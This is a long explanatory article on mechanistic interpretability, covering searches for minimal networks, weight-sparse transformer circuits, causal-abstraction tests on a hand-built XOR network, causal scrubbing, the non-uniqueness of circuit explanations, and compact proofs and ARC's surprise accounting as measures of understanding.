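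At each size it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random starts. If none of them gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples, it moves to a larger size. Once a network succeeds, MIPS searches the smaller sizes, halving the remaining range each time. Michaud and colleagues report that 16 of the 62 tasks needed only one hidden entry, though their table lists 17. The largest number of hidden entries was 81, for converting a strip of grey pixels to black and white while keeping the total brightness close to the original.

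The search does not always find the smallest network. For the parity of the last two bits, the example above, MIPS kept a network with one hidden entry and 229 neurons in its output part. The formula above needs only four neurons, and a network of that size was within the range that MIPS searched. Halving the range relies on training succeeding at every size above the minimum, but five training runs can all fail at a size that is large enough.

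In another example, keeping a running total modulo 7 took four hidden entries, while modulo 8 took 67. In principle, one entry could do either task by storing the ordinary total, if the output part were wide enough to compute the remainder. The jump from 4 to 67 is therefore more likely due to training than to the arithmetic.

Searching for the smallest network can also push part of the mechanism out of the network. For bitwise AND, MIPS kept a purely linear network, which cannot compute AND exactly. The best linear approximation is (c + d)/2 − 1/4, where c and d are the two bits. It gives −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75, which round to the right answers. This formula would have a loss of 0.0303, which matches the figure in the table of results. The network apparently just adds the two bits, and the step that turns the sum into AND happens when someone rounds the output to score it.

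### How far training can be from the minimum

The computer scientist Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. Its results have measured the gap between the smallest network people can train and the smallest they can write by hand. The contest began when Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same request. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644.

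By April 2026, the smallest trained network had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-written one had 10. Both got every test pair right. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets the same challenge for trained networks, so someone may have trained a smaller one since.

Several entrants had earlier seen accuracy drop sharply at about 800 parameters. The obstacle was how people were training the networks, but someone who stopped there could easily have concluded that addition needs about 800 parameters. A hand-written network proves that its size is sufficient. Proving that nothing smaller would work takes a mathematical argument such as Kalman's, because training can fail even when a network is large enough.

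The count of ten parameters is also smaller than the number of connections, because the rules count a value once even if the network uses it in many places. The rules also leave out fixed formulas for marking digit positions. This makes the score closer to program length than to the number of weights. Some entries save parameters by making each number carry more information. For example, one hand-written network with 36 parameters weights the digits by powers of ten and uses 64-bit arithmetic. Such a network has fewer numbers to inspect, but each is harder to interpret.

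### From a minimal network to an algorithm

Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, start an explanation by searching for a minimal network. They study networks that learn a ranking, such as A above B above C and so on, from pairs of neighbours. After each choice, the network receives a signal for right or wrong. It must then judge pairs it has not been shown, such as B and E. Each item is a random list of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1. Some of the network's weights, called plastic weights, change during the task, while the rest stay fixed after training.

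The procedure has four steps:

1. Retrain progressively simpler architectures, and keep the simplest that still does the task well.
2. Record its weights and activity under different conditions.
3. Replace parts of it with cleaner versions, and check by reasoning or retraining that it still works.
4. Work out algebraically what the changes to the plastic weights do, and write the result as an algorithm.

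Levine and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of layers with plastic weights, and whether the plastic weights all changed at the same scale. They did not vary layer width, so their minimal network may not be the one with the fewest neurons.

For ranking, they ended up with a single output neuron. Its fixed weights are 1 for every number in the first item and −1 for every number in the second, and its plastic weights add a learned adjustment. The algorithm they found in this network gives each item a rank, which can differ slightly depending on whether the item comes first or second in a pair. The network subtracts one rank from the other and chooses according to the sign. If the choice is wrong, it moves both ranks by a fixed fraction of the difference.

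Levine and colleagues found that a fraction of 0.7 works for eight items. With that fraction, if two ranks differ by 0.1 in the wrong direction, the update moves each rank by 0.07. The difference becomes −0.04, so the network will get that pair right next time unless another update intervenes. Repeated corrections on neighbouring pairs put the whole list in order, so the network can judge B and E without having seen them together.

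Because this network is simple, Levine and colleagues could prove that its plastic weights settle as long as the learning rate is low enough and some fixed set of weights would rank the training pairs correctly. Proving anything similar about the original networks would be much harder. In simulations, the simple network could learn rankings of up to about 125 items when each item was represented by 100 numbers.

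### A different network from the one in use

Levine and colleagues did not test the minimal network against other methods. Their best network on ranking, which they did not analyse, used two internal learning signals and scored 98.6%, against 90.4% for the version with one. They also replaced the trained learning signal with a simple rule that changes the weights only after mistakes, and they acknowledge that the original signal might produce other behaviour.

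The difference matters in a second task. The networks first learned two separate lists, A to D and E to H, and then saw only that D ranks above E. They had to infer that B ranks above G. Networks whose fixed weights came from training on single lists could already do this, scoring about 92% with one signal and 98% with two. The minimal ranking network can't, because it changes the ranks of only the two items it is shown.

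To explain list linking, Levine and colleagues had to add a hidden layer and a second set of plastic weights. The first set lets the network recall items that appeared with the current ones, and the second stores the outcomes of those earlier trials. An update to D and E can then change the ranks of items not on display. They have not proved that no simpler network could do this.

The one-neuron network thus explains well how a network could learn a ranking, but it is only a how-possibly model, in Craver's sense, of the larger networks. The search removed everything the ranking task did not need, including the parts that made the larger networks behave differently on a new task. The same risk arises whenever someone defines minimality by performance on one task.

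### Many neurons, few connections

A network with too few neurons can also be harder to read, because each neuron has to do several jobs. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features (properties of the input that they respond to) than they have neurons. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a theoretical result that a layer of width d can compute with up to about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. If so, the network with the fewest neurons may be among the hardest to explain.

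In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, giving them many neurons but very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. To test a circuit, they fixed every node outside the circuit at that node's average value. A node here is a neuron, a channel in an attention unit, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the values that pass between layers. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted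 code equally well. Making the sparse model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its performance and made its circuits smaller.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of their connections play no part in this circuit.

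Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close too many. Both predictions held for the circuit, and the first also held for the whole model. This is stronger evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size, because it is the kind of what-if prediction that Craver asks of an explanation. Their simplified description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, however.

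Small circuits can still be misleading. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from February 2026, replicates the main results but argues that the circuits may not match the models' real computations. According to the outline that LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) published with its audio version, the pruning method can find a circuit that performs well on a nonsense task, nodes can play different roles once the rest of the model is removed, and important attention patterns can disappear. The nonsense task result is the most worrying because it suggests that a search for a small circuit can create a mechanism that wasn't already in the model. Gao and colleagues say that their test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

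Removing connections after training, known as pruning, may not help either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning did not give image-recognition transformers simpler circuits. It suggests that sparse training lets a network organise its computation around the few connections it has, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation already organised in another way. If this is right, how simple a network's circuits are depends more on how it became sparse than on how few connections it has.

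Gao and colleagues also estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Some nodes still mix several roles, especially in harder tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still calls it challenging to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A sparse model is a different network from the dense one that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

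*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes a trained dense model and trains it further to use fewer attention connections. In GPT-2, the extra training partly reorganised the computation, so the match between the old and new attention patterns was limited, though reliably better than chance. A circuit found in the sparse version is therefore a useful guess about the dense one, but researchers still have to test it on the dense model.

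## Can a different explanation fit the same network equally well?

A circuit can perform well and still misdescribe the network, so researchers also test explanations by changing something inside the network. An explanation passes if it correctly predicts how the output changes. But two explanations can both pass even if they conflict about what the network does.

A network for XOR ("exclusive or") is small enough to test by hand. The task is to answer 1 when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. This hand-written network does it with three hidden neurons:

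- h1 = ReLU(a)
- h2 = ReLU(b)
- h3 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- y = h1 + h2 − 2h3

The network answers 1 if y is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

| Input (a, b) | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One explanation, the "unless both" account, is that the network outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, unless both are. In this account, h3 detects that both bits are 1. A rival "two cases" account is that the network separately detects when only a is 1 and when only b is 1, and outputs 1 in either case. Both accounts give the right output for every input, so we can't tell them apart from the outputs alone.

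### Three tests of an explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes three measures that researchers use. One is circuit error, the share of inputs on which a circuit, run without the rest of the network, gives a different answer from the whole network. Deleting h3 leaves a circuit that wrongly answers 1 for (1, 1), so its error is 1/4. A circuit with no error is sufficient for the task, but the score doesn't show what the circuit's parts do.

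A mapping translates the values of neurons into the variables of an explanation. For example, it might translate h3 = 1 into "both bits are 1". The mapping is consistent if running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then following the explanation. For the input (1, 1), the network gives y = 0, which translates to the answer 0. Translating first gives "at least one bit is 1" and "both bits are 1", and the "unless both" explanation then also gives the answer 0.

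Consistency on real inputs is a weak test of an explanation. The three neurons could hold eight combinations of 0s and 1s, but real inputs produce only four of them. A rule for the output step could assign either output to each of the other four, so 16 different rules are consistent with this network.

An interchange intervention can produce the missing combinations. The experimenter runs the network on a base input but replaces one part's value with the value that part had on another input, called the source. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing h3 changes it from 0 to 1, so y becomes 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and the answer changes from 1 to 0. The answer should also be 0 under the "unless both" account, because at least one bit is still 1 but "both bits are 1" has become true.

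Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the explanation agree after the swap. Four possible bases and four possible sources make 16 pairs, and the "unless both" account agrees with the network on all of them. These swaps also produce the four combinations that never arise naturally, so only one of the 16 rules still fits the network.

The "two cases" account does worse: it is right for 13 of the 16 pairs. h1 is the natural place to look for "a without b". With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, "a without b" is false in both runs, so the output should stay at 0. But the swap changes h1 from 0 to 1, and the network outputs 1.

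Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network that have the same effects. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even an exact match does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

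### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes an early method for testing a whole explanation at once. The method uses the explanation to determine which of the network's internal values can be replaced with their values on other inputs. If the explanation says that a neuron only encodes whether a number is greater than 3, its value for 5 can replace its value for 8. If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, its value on any other input can be used. The method works backwards from the output, making as many of these swaps as the explanation allows and choosing each replacement at random. If the explanation is correct, the network should perform as well as before.

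Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that reads up to 40 brackets and decides whether they balance. It has three layers with two attention heads each. The researchers believed that two heads checked whether the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of opening and closing ones, and that another head checked, reading from right to left, whether the opening brackets ever outnumbered the closing ones.

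Each explanation's score runs from 0%, if the error is as high as when the correct answers are shuffled, to 100%, if the error matches the original network's. The account of the three heads scored 93%. Adding details of how the two counting heads got their information reduced this to 88%, while adding details of the other head instead reduced it to 84%. With both sets of details, the score was 72%, and the network classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with almost all before the swaps.

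So the broad account held up better than the detailed one. But an account could also score high while missing a step. An earlier version of the three-head account left out the check for an opening bracket and still scored 88%, and the researchers could not have identified the missing step from that score.

Redwood Research warned that some false explanations would pass the test. If two features always occur together in the data, they permit the same swaps, so the test gives the same result whichever one the explanation names. An explanation can also score too well by ignoring a part of the network that normally makes performance worse. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution was its negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

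### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers normally test only the explanations they have thought of. Stanford's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that if they test the wrong ones, they can miss the actual causal structure. Méloux and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 18 connections. Keeping or deleting each connection gives 262,144 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. They searched in two directions and kept the weights fixed throughout, so the results can't be due to separately trained networks learning different algorithms.

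An exhaustive circuit-first search found 85 circuits with no error. Together, these circuits had 45,543 consistent labellings of their neurons as logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The algorithm-first search started with two formulas for XOR and tested ways to match the steps of each formula to groups of neurons. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

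They then repeated the searches on many more networks:

| Change | Circuit-first search | Algorithm-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Widening each hidden layer from 2 neurons to 5 | Median rises from 38 readings to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 mappings to 3,700 |
| Training on more gates at once | Fewer readings, up to four gates | Fewer mappings, up to four gates |
| Adding noise to the training inputs | Average rises from 107,000 readings to 285,000 | No significant change (about 9.9 mappings either way) |

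No network in the size experiment had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. Training on several gates lowered the counts, probably because the network had fewer spare components for each gate, but they no longer fell significantly beyond four gates. Noise cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each remaining circuit had about seven times as many readings.

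The circuit-first counts leave out some explanations, because in these repeated experiments Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network and never let a gate span several neurons. They also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a gate. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

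### How many of these explanations really differ?

The counts also include many explanations that barely differ. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and many readings differ by even less.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from a second XOR network. In the first two readings, each neuron has the same value in both for every input. They differ only in the rule that computes the output from two earlier values, r and s, which is "not r" in one reading and "s and not r" in the other. These rules give different outputs only when r and s are both 0, which no input produces. Merging all readings that differ only in this way reduces the 24 to six.

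The remaining six differ in their cutoff between 0 and 1. Each first-layer neuron in this network's circuit has its highest value when neither bit is 1, a lower value when one is, and its lowest when both are. A researcher who sets a low cutoff will label the neuron "not both", while one who sets a high cutoff will label it "neither". Both labels are true, and they seem to conflict only because the search allowed two values for a neuron that has at least three.

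Of the 56 XOR formulas that the researchers tested on this second network, four had perfect interchange scores. But "at least one, and not both" is the same test as "neither none nor both" with some of the 0s and 1s relabelled, so only two of the four formulas are distinct. One computes XOR from "at least one" and "both". The other does the same, then checks again that at least one bit is 1.

Some of the readings do conflict. The researchers could assign "at least one bit is 1" to either of two neurons and still get a perfect score, and the readings differ on whether the second check is part of the mechanism. The study therefore shows that the tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, though the 45,543 readings do not necessarily describe that many different mechanisms.

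A network will always have explanations that differ in detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that every circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, though not a useful one, and that changing the level of abstraction produces others. Explanations at different levels can all be true, so the troubling cases are those in which two explanations at the same level cannot both be right.

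### Mappings that can fit anything

The "two cases" account of the three-neuron network failed when we looked for its variables in single neurons, but it succeeds if each variable can be a combination of neurons. Let p = h1 − h3 and q = h2 − h3. Then p is 1 only for the input (1, 0), and q is 1 only for (0, 1), which are the two cases. The output is y = p + q. If an experimenter replaces p with its value from another input and leaves q and h3 unchanged, the network's output matches the account's prediction for all 16 pairs of inputs.

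This mapping is a change of basis, and trained networks often seem to need one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network trained to classify two pairs of objects as alike if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Earlier work by Geiger and others had failed to find the intermediate answers, such as "the first pair matches", in any group of neurons, but rotating the hidden state made them visible.

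Networks may also store information in nonlinear ways, so there is no obvious reason to allow only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that does the task, given a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, and each layer must keep enough information to identify the input. Setting a layer's values must also be able to produce any output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables.

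A mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If the hidden state identifies the input, the mapping can look up the input and calculate whatever variable the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can look up the answer that the algorithm would give and return a hidden state that makes the network produce it. The algorithm would then get a perfect score even though the network never runs it.

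This trick can fail when a layer loses information about the input. Suppose an XOR network's hidden layer holds only a + b and h3. Its hidden state is then identical for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no mapping, however complicated, can recover "a without b". The theorem does not apply to such a layer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that the problem arises in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible mapping gave an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% for a network with random weights. They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on working out which of two named people receives something. The mapping scored 100% on versions of Pythia with random weights, which cannot do the task.

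Their mappings worked on new examples with names seen in training, but failed on examples with unseen names. This suggests that the mappings had memorised details instead of finding a general mechanism. Linear mappings followed the largest model's progress in training more closely, though they sometimes scored higher than the model. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is independent reason to think the information is linear, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

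Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They grant that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each mapping lets an experimenter control the network, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. They imagine a program that stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but not whether the second pair matches. The missing fact follows from the other two, so a suitable mapping makes the program appear to store it. But intervening on that supposed variable can mean rewriting the rule that computes the final answer.

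For Geiger and colleagues, the right limits on the mapping depend on what the explanation is for. People usually want to know how a system will behave on unfamiliar inputs or after more training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair for a match, the same method should work for arrows. A mapping that uses the system's own way of storing information has a better chance of predicting this than one that treats each known input as a special case. The failure on new names supports this reply, but Geiger and colleagues do not offer a general rule for choosing the mapping.

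Comparison with random networks is another safeguard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. In a similar test on BERT, a language model, a simple classifier could tell from any layer whether a film review was positive. It did better than guessing, but not significantly better than on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. That experiment tested what information a layer contains, but the same comparison would catch an alignment that works just as well on an untrained network.

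### Do larger networks have the same problem?

Nobody can enumerate every explanation of a language model, and the evidence from partial searches is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the input statistics while keeping the task the same produced different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were interchangeable in function, so their differences may be weak evidence about the mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The results are compatible because the first study varied the inputs and the second varied the method, but the second result is more worrying for anyone who publishes a single circuit.

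*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took small groups of neurons from language models and tested every subset. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Uniqueness may therefore vary between inputs to the same model.

Stricter tests can reject some circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should be consistent across inputs for one task and different from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole layers or attention heads were consistent but much the same for every task, while those made of individual neurons were specific to a task but changed from input to input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under small changes to the examples used to find it. A stable circuit is more trustworthy, though a method could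 still return the same wrong circuit every time.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

People who think a network runs one particular algorithm have the strongest reason to want a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that papers routinely refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as though there could be only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who believes there is a single algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives, though the paper does not require that belief.

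The two accounts of the three-neuron XOR network are compatible. The sums h1 + h2 − 2h3 and (h1 − h3) + (h2 − h3) are equal, so a line of algebra converts one account into the other. Someone who knows both, and why they agree, understands the network better than someone who accepts only one. In Méloux and colleagues' network, by contrast, no such algebra shows that the two possible locations for "at least one bit is 1" are equivalent.

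On a pragmatic view, an explanation needn't be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network, but someone has to decide which predictions count. Both accounts of the three-neuron network meet this standard when the inputs are bits. The labels "both bits are 1" and "the inputs add up to more than 1" are both right about h3 for every input in the table. If the input is (2, 0), however, h3 is 1 and the network outputs 0, while someone using the first label would wrongly predict that h3 stays off and the output is 1. No interchange between ordinary bits can reveal this difference, which is the problem of correlated features that Redwood Research described.

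*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines when an explanation is unique. A researcher specifies the questions that an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The problem is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researcher has agreed don't matter. When perfect explanations exist, extra questions can only rule some of them out. For example, adding the input (2, 0) to the questions about XOR rules out the explanation "both bits are 1".

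The simplest of the remaining explanations can be wrong, although simplicity is the most familiar way to choose among them. Suppose a network consists of two copies of the three-neuron network side by side, with their values of y added together. When exactly one bit is 1, the total is 2, and either copy alone would give 1, which is still above one half. The two copies are the smallest perfect circuits. They are equally simple, and each leaves out half of what the network does. Forcing one copy's y to zero leaves every answer unchanged, so neither copy is necessary. The right explanation is that either copy is enough, and this explanation is larger than each circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a similar example to argue that such redundancy calls for more interventions, while simplicity helps when there is just too little evidence. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments,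 choosing the circuits with the fewest parts also left more than one explanation.

Restricting the mapping prevents it from performing computation that is then credited to the network, but doesn't ensure that only one explanation fits. Méloux and colleagues restricted their mappings to separate groups of neurons, with no mixing between groups, and still found several explanations that fit perfectly. A rule that allowed all linear mappings would allow at least as many.

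The most demanding proposal is to account for everything in the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction requires an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. For the three-neuron network, the formula y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) does this. It gives the right result for (2, 0) and shows why the two accounts agree on bits. A list of formulas is not yet an explanation a person can use, and a network with two layers of three neurons already needs a longer list. But the formulas can still be used to check the labels. Here they show that h3 measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, so the label "both bits are 1" is accurate only when the inputs are bits.

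## Can understanding be measured by what the weights let us prove or predict?

When a network is too large for a readable list of formulas, researchers need another way to measure how much of it an explanation captures. One proposal is to measure how much work the explanation saves in finding out how well the network performs. For example, nobody could check the hand-written two-neuron network on every pair of numbers, because there are infinitely many. But anyone who knows that the network subtracts one number from the other can prove in one line that it is right for every unequal pair.

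### Proofs of different lengths

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. A computer can check all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the transformers got 99.92% of them right on average.

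The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input (10, 12, 5, 11), the 12 gets about 73% of the attention, the 11 21% and the 10 6%, so 12 should end up with the highest score. A path also runs from the last number to the output without passing through the head, but it contributes very little.

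A compact proof establishes a bound on a network's accuracy and is shorter than checking every input. Each proof in this study combines a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Unlike the Dafny proof of the extracted adder program, these proofs are about the trained networks themselves.

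Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. These four show the range:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

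The second strategy relies on the head computing an average. Take the input (7, 20, 3, 11) and compare it with lists that keep 20 as the largest number and 11 as the last, but use at most one of 7 and 3, such as (7, 20, 7, 11) and (3, 20, 3, 11). Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all of these simpler lists, it must be right on the original, because a mixture of 7s and 3s can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does alone. The proof then only has to check combinations of three numbers, however long the list is. This makes it about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

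### Why short proofs give weak bounds

To shorten the proofs further, Gross and colleagues had to stop considering every combination of three numbers. Instead, they worked out the worst case for each of several parts of the network separately and added the results. The total never overstates the right answer's score, but it can be far too low. Suppose two parts of a network add to the right answer's score. On half the inputs the first adds 5 and the second adds 1, and on the other half it's the reverse. The right answer always scores 6, but the two worst cases add up to only 2. If the best wrong answer always scores 3, the network gets every input right, but this method can't prove that for any of them.

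The averaging step in the table recovers some of the loss. It adds one part's average contribution for each kind of input to the other part before finding the worst case. In the example, this brings the guaranteed score back to 6. In the real networks, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no increase in length.

Errors do more damage when they pass through several steps. The table of attention scores for every pair of numbers is a product of several matrices. One pattern in the table, in which attention depends only on a number's size, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole table with this pattern causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying, and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting proof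 guaranteed nothing useful. In another family of short proofs, a cruder bound on the direct path's error cut the guaranteed accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

A proof in effect sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values they could take. This is much harsher than fixing them at their average values, as Gao and colleagues did.

How tight a bound a proof gives seems to depend partly on how faithful its explanation is. Proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone, although in the clearest case this difference accounted for only about 40% of the variation. Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, given what each proof assumes about its structure. The count was about a billion for the brute-force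 check, about 16,000 for the three-number proof, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter proofs.

That is reasonable evidence that short proofs require understanding, but there is less evidence that they produce it. Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks behaved before writing the proofs, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

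ARC funded this work but drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. ARC's June 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks because proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question.

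Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each 1 or −1. Without further information, a proof has to allow for a total error of 100. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 10. But a proof can use the smaller figure only if someone first proves that the signs are unrelated, and it is often very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. ARC gives the digits of π as an example. Everyone expects a tenth of them to be 0, because nobody has found a reason for one digit to be more common than another, but in 2024 a proof seemed out of reach.

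ARC would accept this kind of reasoning. A heuristic explanation is a best guess that treats quantities as unrelated except where someone has pointed out structure. The guess can be wrong, and anyone who finds more structure can revise it. Researchers already reason this way about circuits. If a neuron that detects curves feeds into another neuron, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal until someone finds one that does.

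Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a transformer of the same design that finds the largest of ten different numbers. It has about 550 quadrillion possible inputs, so nobody could check them all. Wu's method estimates the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. It treats each possible largest number in turn and follows these steps:

1. Calculate the range of attention scores that the largest number and the other numbers can receive.
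2. Convert the scores into shares of attention, treating the other numbers' scores as independent of one another.
3. Add up the contributions to each possible answer's score, treating the main terms as independent.
4. Convert these scores into a probability for the right answer.

At each step, the method stores a range of values as ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution.

The independence assumptions are not strictly true. For example, a number's size affects both how much attention it gets and what the head copies from it, but the third step treats these as unrelated. The method still estimated 0.99992 for a network whose true figure was about 0.99990, but this is weak evidence for the method because guessing 1 for every well-trained network would also have been very close. Wu ran a harder test by adding random noise to the weights, which made the network's performance vary.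 Over 100 noisy copies, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Running the network on 400 random inputs would typically give an estimate at least as accurate.

### Counting surprise in bits

There is no obvious way to decide whether a shorter proof with a looser bound is better than a longer proof with a tighter one. ARC's surprise accounting measures both length and bound in bits. It adds the surprise of the explanation, meaning the coincidences it relies on, to the surprise that remains once someone knows the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly calling one toss of a fair coin has a surprise of one bit.

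ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into two halves, each with seven gates that are each AND or OR, and NOT gates on some wires. A final gate combines the two halves. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
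|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output could just as easily have been FALSE, so each TRUE carries one bit of information. If we know that the final gate is an OR, each TRUE carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND.

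Next, someone compares the 15 pairs of matching wires in the two halves. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, and at first it explains little. It makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%.

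The last observation, about the seven pairs of gates, takes seven more bits and explains everything left. "Not (x and y)" means the same as "not x or not y", so swapping the ANDs and ORs in this way makes one half the negation of the other. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

By ARC's definition, which uses this score, someone fully understands a network if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. ARC chose one half of the circuit at random and then set the other half and the final gate to match, which fixed 23 two-way choices. The best explanation also scores 23 bits, so the circuit passes the test and there is no reason to look for a better explanation.

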